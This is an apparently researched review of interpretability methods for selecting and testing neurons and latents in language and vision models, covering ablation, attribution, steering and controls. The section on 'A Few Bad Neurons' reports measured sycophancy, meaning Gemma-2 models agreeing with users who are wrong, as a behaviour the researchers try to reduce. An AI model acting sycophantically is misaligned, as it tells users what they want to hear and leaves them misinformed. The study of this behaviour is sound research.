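Removing the ten filters that Neuron Shapley ranked highest lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Reducing accuracy to chance took about twice as many filters when they were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method. The comparison favours Neuron Shapley because the test measures damage from removal, which is also what Neuron Shapley ranks by. But researchers who plan to remove units need to know how much damage removal does.

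A filter can have a negative value, meaning the network tends to do better without it. Ghorbani and Zou looked for such filters in a version of SqueezeNet that classified faces by gender and made many errors on black women. They used accuracy on a balanced set of faces as the payoff. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy for black women from 54.7% to 81.9% and lowered accuracy on the original data only slightly.

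Neuron Shapley takes a lot of compute for language models. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, about 27 times as many as Inception-v3 has filters, and each step of each random order needs a new evaluation. Recent studies of language models have mostly chosen units with a score that takes less compute, then intervened only on those.

### Language units chosen by contrast

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. They gave 18 models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They then ranked the units purely by association, using Welch's t-statistic, which is the difference between a unit's average activation magnitudes on the two sets, divided by the standard error of that difference.

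They then ablated the top units in ten of the models and compared the damage with that from ablating three random sets of the same size. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding for six of the ten models.

| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% ablated | Random 0.125% ablated | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 69.2 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 49.0 | 67.9 |
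| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 74.8 | 54.2 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 77.7 | 54.9 | 77.3 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 40.4 | 70.9 |

In Llama-2-7B, 0.125% is only 164 of 131,072 units. There were only three random sets, but the pattern was the same in all ten models, so chance is not a plausible explanation. In this case, a ranking by association found units that the models depend on.

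It is less clear that these units are specialised for language. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. They argue that the contrast tends to select these outliers, and that setting them to zero would severely damage a model whatever their function. LLaMA2-13B shows that such damage is possible, since setting its massive activations to zero ruined the model but setting them to their mean values did not.

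The size of a unit's values can't by itself explain why the unit was selected, because multiplying them all by a constant leaves its t-statistic unchanged. But an outlier's values may differ reliably between sentences and non-words. The residual stream carries the same dimension from layer to layer, so one outlier could appear in the list many times. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation, and with random units of similar magnitude, would test Hanna and colleagues' explanation.

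The benchmarks can't establish specialisation either, because the model receives every task as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand any question, including one about arithmetic.

The same approach was less successful for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by contrasting hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social understanding units by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found evidence of specialised reasoning units in three of ten models and of specialised social units in four.

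Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated these tests on 11 language models and five models that also process images. Ablating the top 1% of units did not reduce performance significantly more than ablating random units. On one mathematics benchmark, ablating the least active units reduced performance the most. Ablating units from the arithmetic contrast affected social reasoning more than ablating those from the false-belief contrast.

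The social contrast used only ten stories of each kind, which is very little data for ranking more than 100,000 units. Selecting a fixed 1% also provides no error control, because the top 1% of 131,072 units would contain 1,310 units even if none of them responded to false beliefs.

Results for grammar are more encouraging. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used a similar contrast to select units for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. They found that these units causally support performance.

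### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by their estimated effect on the model's output. The task was to continue a phrase such as "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They used 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts to choose neurons for each of four sentence templates, then tested those neurons on 40 other pairs.

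The RelP score is a variant of attribution patching that treats attention weights and some other nonlinear factors as constants when computing the gradient. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the tested version of integrated gradients, and it usually found smaller sets of neurons that worked equally well.

To test a set, they kept the chosen neurons working and set all the others to their averages. Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. They measured

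faithfulness = [m(chosen neurons working) − m(no neurons working)] / [m(all neurons working) − m(no neurons working)].

If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron ablated and 3.6 with only the chosen neurons working, faithfulness is 0.9. The second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the chosen neurons and keeps the rest. An ideal set has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, meaning it is enough for the task and the remaining neurons can't replace it.

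About 200 neurons came close to both ideals. This is less than 0.05% of the model's neurons, and the true share is smaller because the count includes the same neuron again at each token position. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they used the output dimensions of the same part of each layer instead of neurons. This advantage for neurons follows from Gurnee and colleagues' argument about separate nonlinear functions.

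The attention heads stayed active throughout this test, so the 200 neurons are not a complete mechanism for agreement. The test pairs also came from the same templates as the training pairs, and other sentence structures may depend on other neurons.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found a neuron in layer 23 that seemed to promote naming a capital. Setting its activation between zero and twice its normal value could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions. This is strong evidence that one neuron can control a step in an answer, at least for questions of this form.

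### Retraining units chosen by a sycophancy probe

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a probe to choose units, then retrained those units instead of ablating or steering them. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong, in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

O'Brien and colleagues trained a linear probe on SAE latents from several layers to recognise sycophantic answers. They passed the probe's weights through the SAE's decoder to get a score for each dimension of the MLP's input. They selected the highest-scoring dimensions, about 3% of them, and trained only the weights that read from or write to those dimensions. They call the selected units neurons, but these units are closer to residual-stream dimensions.

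The table shows how often each model preferred the sycophantic answer to a neutral one on three sets of questions.

| Questions about | Gemma-2-2B, before | Gemma-2-2B, after | Gemma-2-9B, before | Gemma-2-9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

Sycophancy fell on two sets but rose on the political questions in both models, although O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as an improvement on all three. Choosing randomly between two answers would give 50%, so the smaller model may have stopped distinguishing between the answers on the first two sets rather than learned to resist the user.

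The experiment is weak evidence that the selected units cause sycophancy. Training can give a unit a new role, and O'Brien and colleagues did not retrain a random 3% of units for comparison. Choosing units with a probe on ordinary activations gave broadly similar results, so the SAE may not have been necessary.

### Predicting which latents will steer

Latents that look alike can have very different effects. In *Circuits Updates*, which reports preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) compare two latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that models how layers transform activations. Both latents are active on the word "green" and directly promote green-related words. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one latent changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

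The two latents had different effects because they connected to different later latents. The effective one connected to latents for naming colours, including one for the word "green", while the other connected mainly to latents for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent steered the model on a given prompt. They asked a language model, Opus 4.7, to rank the latents in each group, and scored the position of the correct one from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Random ranking would average 0.5. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.446 when given only the texts that activated each latent and the words that latent promoted. Adding the strongest downstream connections improved the average to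 0.355. The connections helped, but ten groups is a small sample and the predictions were still often wrong. The improvement makes sense because the connections contain information about later layers that a table of activations lacks.

A latent that is easy to describe is not necessarily good for steering either. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could use a description of a latent to predict which texts activate it. They measured steering by whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and stayed fluent.

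Across the 90 SAEs, the interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. In about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering, compared with 50% by chance. The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't directly show how the two scores are related among the latents of one SAE.

Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B, on a scale from 0 to 2. Among these latents, the correlation between steering score and interpretability fell to 0.08, which was not significantly different from zero.

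The method also beat Arad and colleagues' output score, which measures how much amplifying a latent promotes its associated tokens. The reported advantage of 52.52% is the difference between the two methods' average gains over no selection, 128% and 75%. The new method's average scores were 13% to 41% higher than those achieved with the output score. Part of this advantage may come from trying several groups of latents for each SAE and keeping the one that steered best.

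### Zero, mean and resampled values

The replacement value can change which units look important. Suppose a unit's activation is 4 on negative reviews and 6 on positive ones, and a later layer subtracts 5 from it. The result is normally −1 or +1.

- **Zero ablation** makes the result −5 on every review, far outside its normal range. The average squared change is 26.
- **Mean ablation** makes the result 0 on every review, and the average squared change is 1.
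- **Resampling** uses the unit's value from a randomly chosen review. Half the time nothing changes, and half the time the result has the wrong sign. The average squared change is 2.

Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling all remove the unit's information about the review, but zero ablation makes the unit look 26 times as important as mean ablation does. Mean ablation can also set a unit to a value it never normally has, such as 5 for this unit. Resampling uses only values the unit really takes, but may combine them with other units' activations in ways that never occur in ordinary text.

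Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of misleading new information "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement value that changes the model's predictions least. They compared this method, optimal ablation, with other ablation methods on GPT-2 Small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name.

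The standard for comparison was counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from a matching sentence with different names. This keeps most of the context realistic but requires a suitable matching sentence for every prompt. For the median component, the last column compares the damage from optimal ablation with the damage from each method.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage |
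|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 18% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation therefore came from the replacement value rather than the lost information. These components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, so the percentages may differ for single units. Optimal ablation also needs a separate optimisation for each component, so mean ablation is more practical for thousands of units.

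Resampling can do much more damage when the values come from unrelated text. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, ablated a random half of the units in Mistral-7B's attention heads. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 48% when they replaced the units' activations with zeros, 50% with means and 51% with each unit's most common value. It fell to 18–27% with activations from random characters, random tokens or generated text. Effect sizes are therefore not comparable between studies that used different replacements.

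### Redundancy and compensation

Gradients can miss redundant units for the same reason that single ablations do, but joint ablations can help detect them. If ablating ten units together does far more damage than the sum of their separate effects, they are probably redundant. Testing every pair is rarely practical, because 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs, but a researcher can cluster correlated units and ablate each cluster together.

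Training affects how redundant a network's filters are. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which randomly switches off filters during training. Its filters had Shapley values closer to zero, and it tolerated the loss of almost half of its lowest-ranked filters. But removing the 30 highest-ranked filters ruined its performance, so even a network trained for redundancy can depend on a few units.

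Compensation differs from redundancy because the backup unit becomes active only after the ablation. Suppose unit A is normally 1, a later unit C equals 1 − A, and the output is A + C. C is then normally 0 and the output is 1. If a researcher sets A to 0, C rises to 1 and the output stays at 1, so A seems to have no effect. If the researcher also holds C at its original value of 0, the output falls to 0, which shows A's direct effect.

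Both results are correct. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs the total effect, which includes compensation. The direct effect measures what A normally contributes.

Hanna and colleagues also warn that damage from an ablation doesn't show that the researcher has found all the relevant units. Removing one essential unit can break a process that involves hundreds of others. Arora and colleagues' faithfulness test addresses this by checking whether the chosen neurons are enough when the others no longer respond to the input.

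### A practical order of work

A researcher with a labelled set of texts could combine the methods as follows, using separate texts for each step.

1. **Screen with error control.** Use one row per text. Knockoffs suit a search for units that add information beyond the others, if their assumptions are plausible. Boruta suits a search for every informative unit, but its selections need checking on new texts.
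2. **Rank by gradient.** Choose the output to measure and the edit to make, then estimate the edit's effect for each unit. For large edits, compute the gradient at several points between the original and edited activations.
3. **Confirm by intervention.** On held-out prompts, ablate the top units singly and together, with at least two replacement values. Compare the results with those for random units matched for activity.

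The screen in step 1 will discard units that affect the output without being associated with the label, such as the constant units in the first section. Attribution patching takes little enough compute that the gradient ranking can also cover the whole layer. Units that rank high in that ranking but fail the screen are worth testing separately.

The random units in step 3 should come from the same layers as the selected ones. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) used this control for 5,228 neurons chosen for their connection to parts of speech. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with about 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in each layer.

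If the selected units are unusually active, random units from the same layer are a poor control, because ablating a nearly inactive unit changes almost nothing. A better control matches each selected unit with a random one from the same layer that is active about as often and whose activation changes by about as much when ablated. The number of matched sets limits how low the p-value can be. If ablating the selected set does more damage than ablating any of 99 matched sets, the p-value is 1/100, but with only three matched sets it can't be lower than 1/4.

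The test should also measure an output that the units are not supposed to affect. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) selected neurons for Chinese and for English in 17 models, then ablated each set and measured the damage to both languages. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in every model. In 12 of the 17, ablating the English neurons did not clearly hurt English more than Chinese. This difference between the languages reversed when the neurons were chosen with a different method. It is therefore worth repeating the test with a second ranking method before describing a set of neurons as specific to one language.
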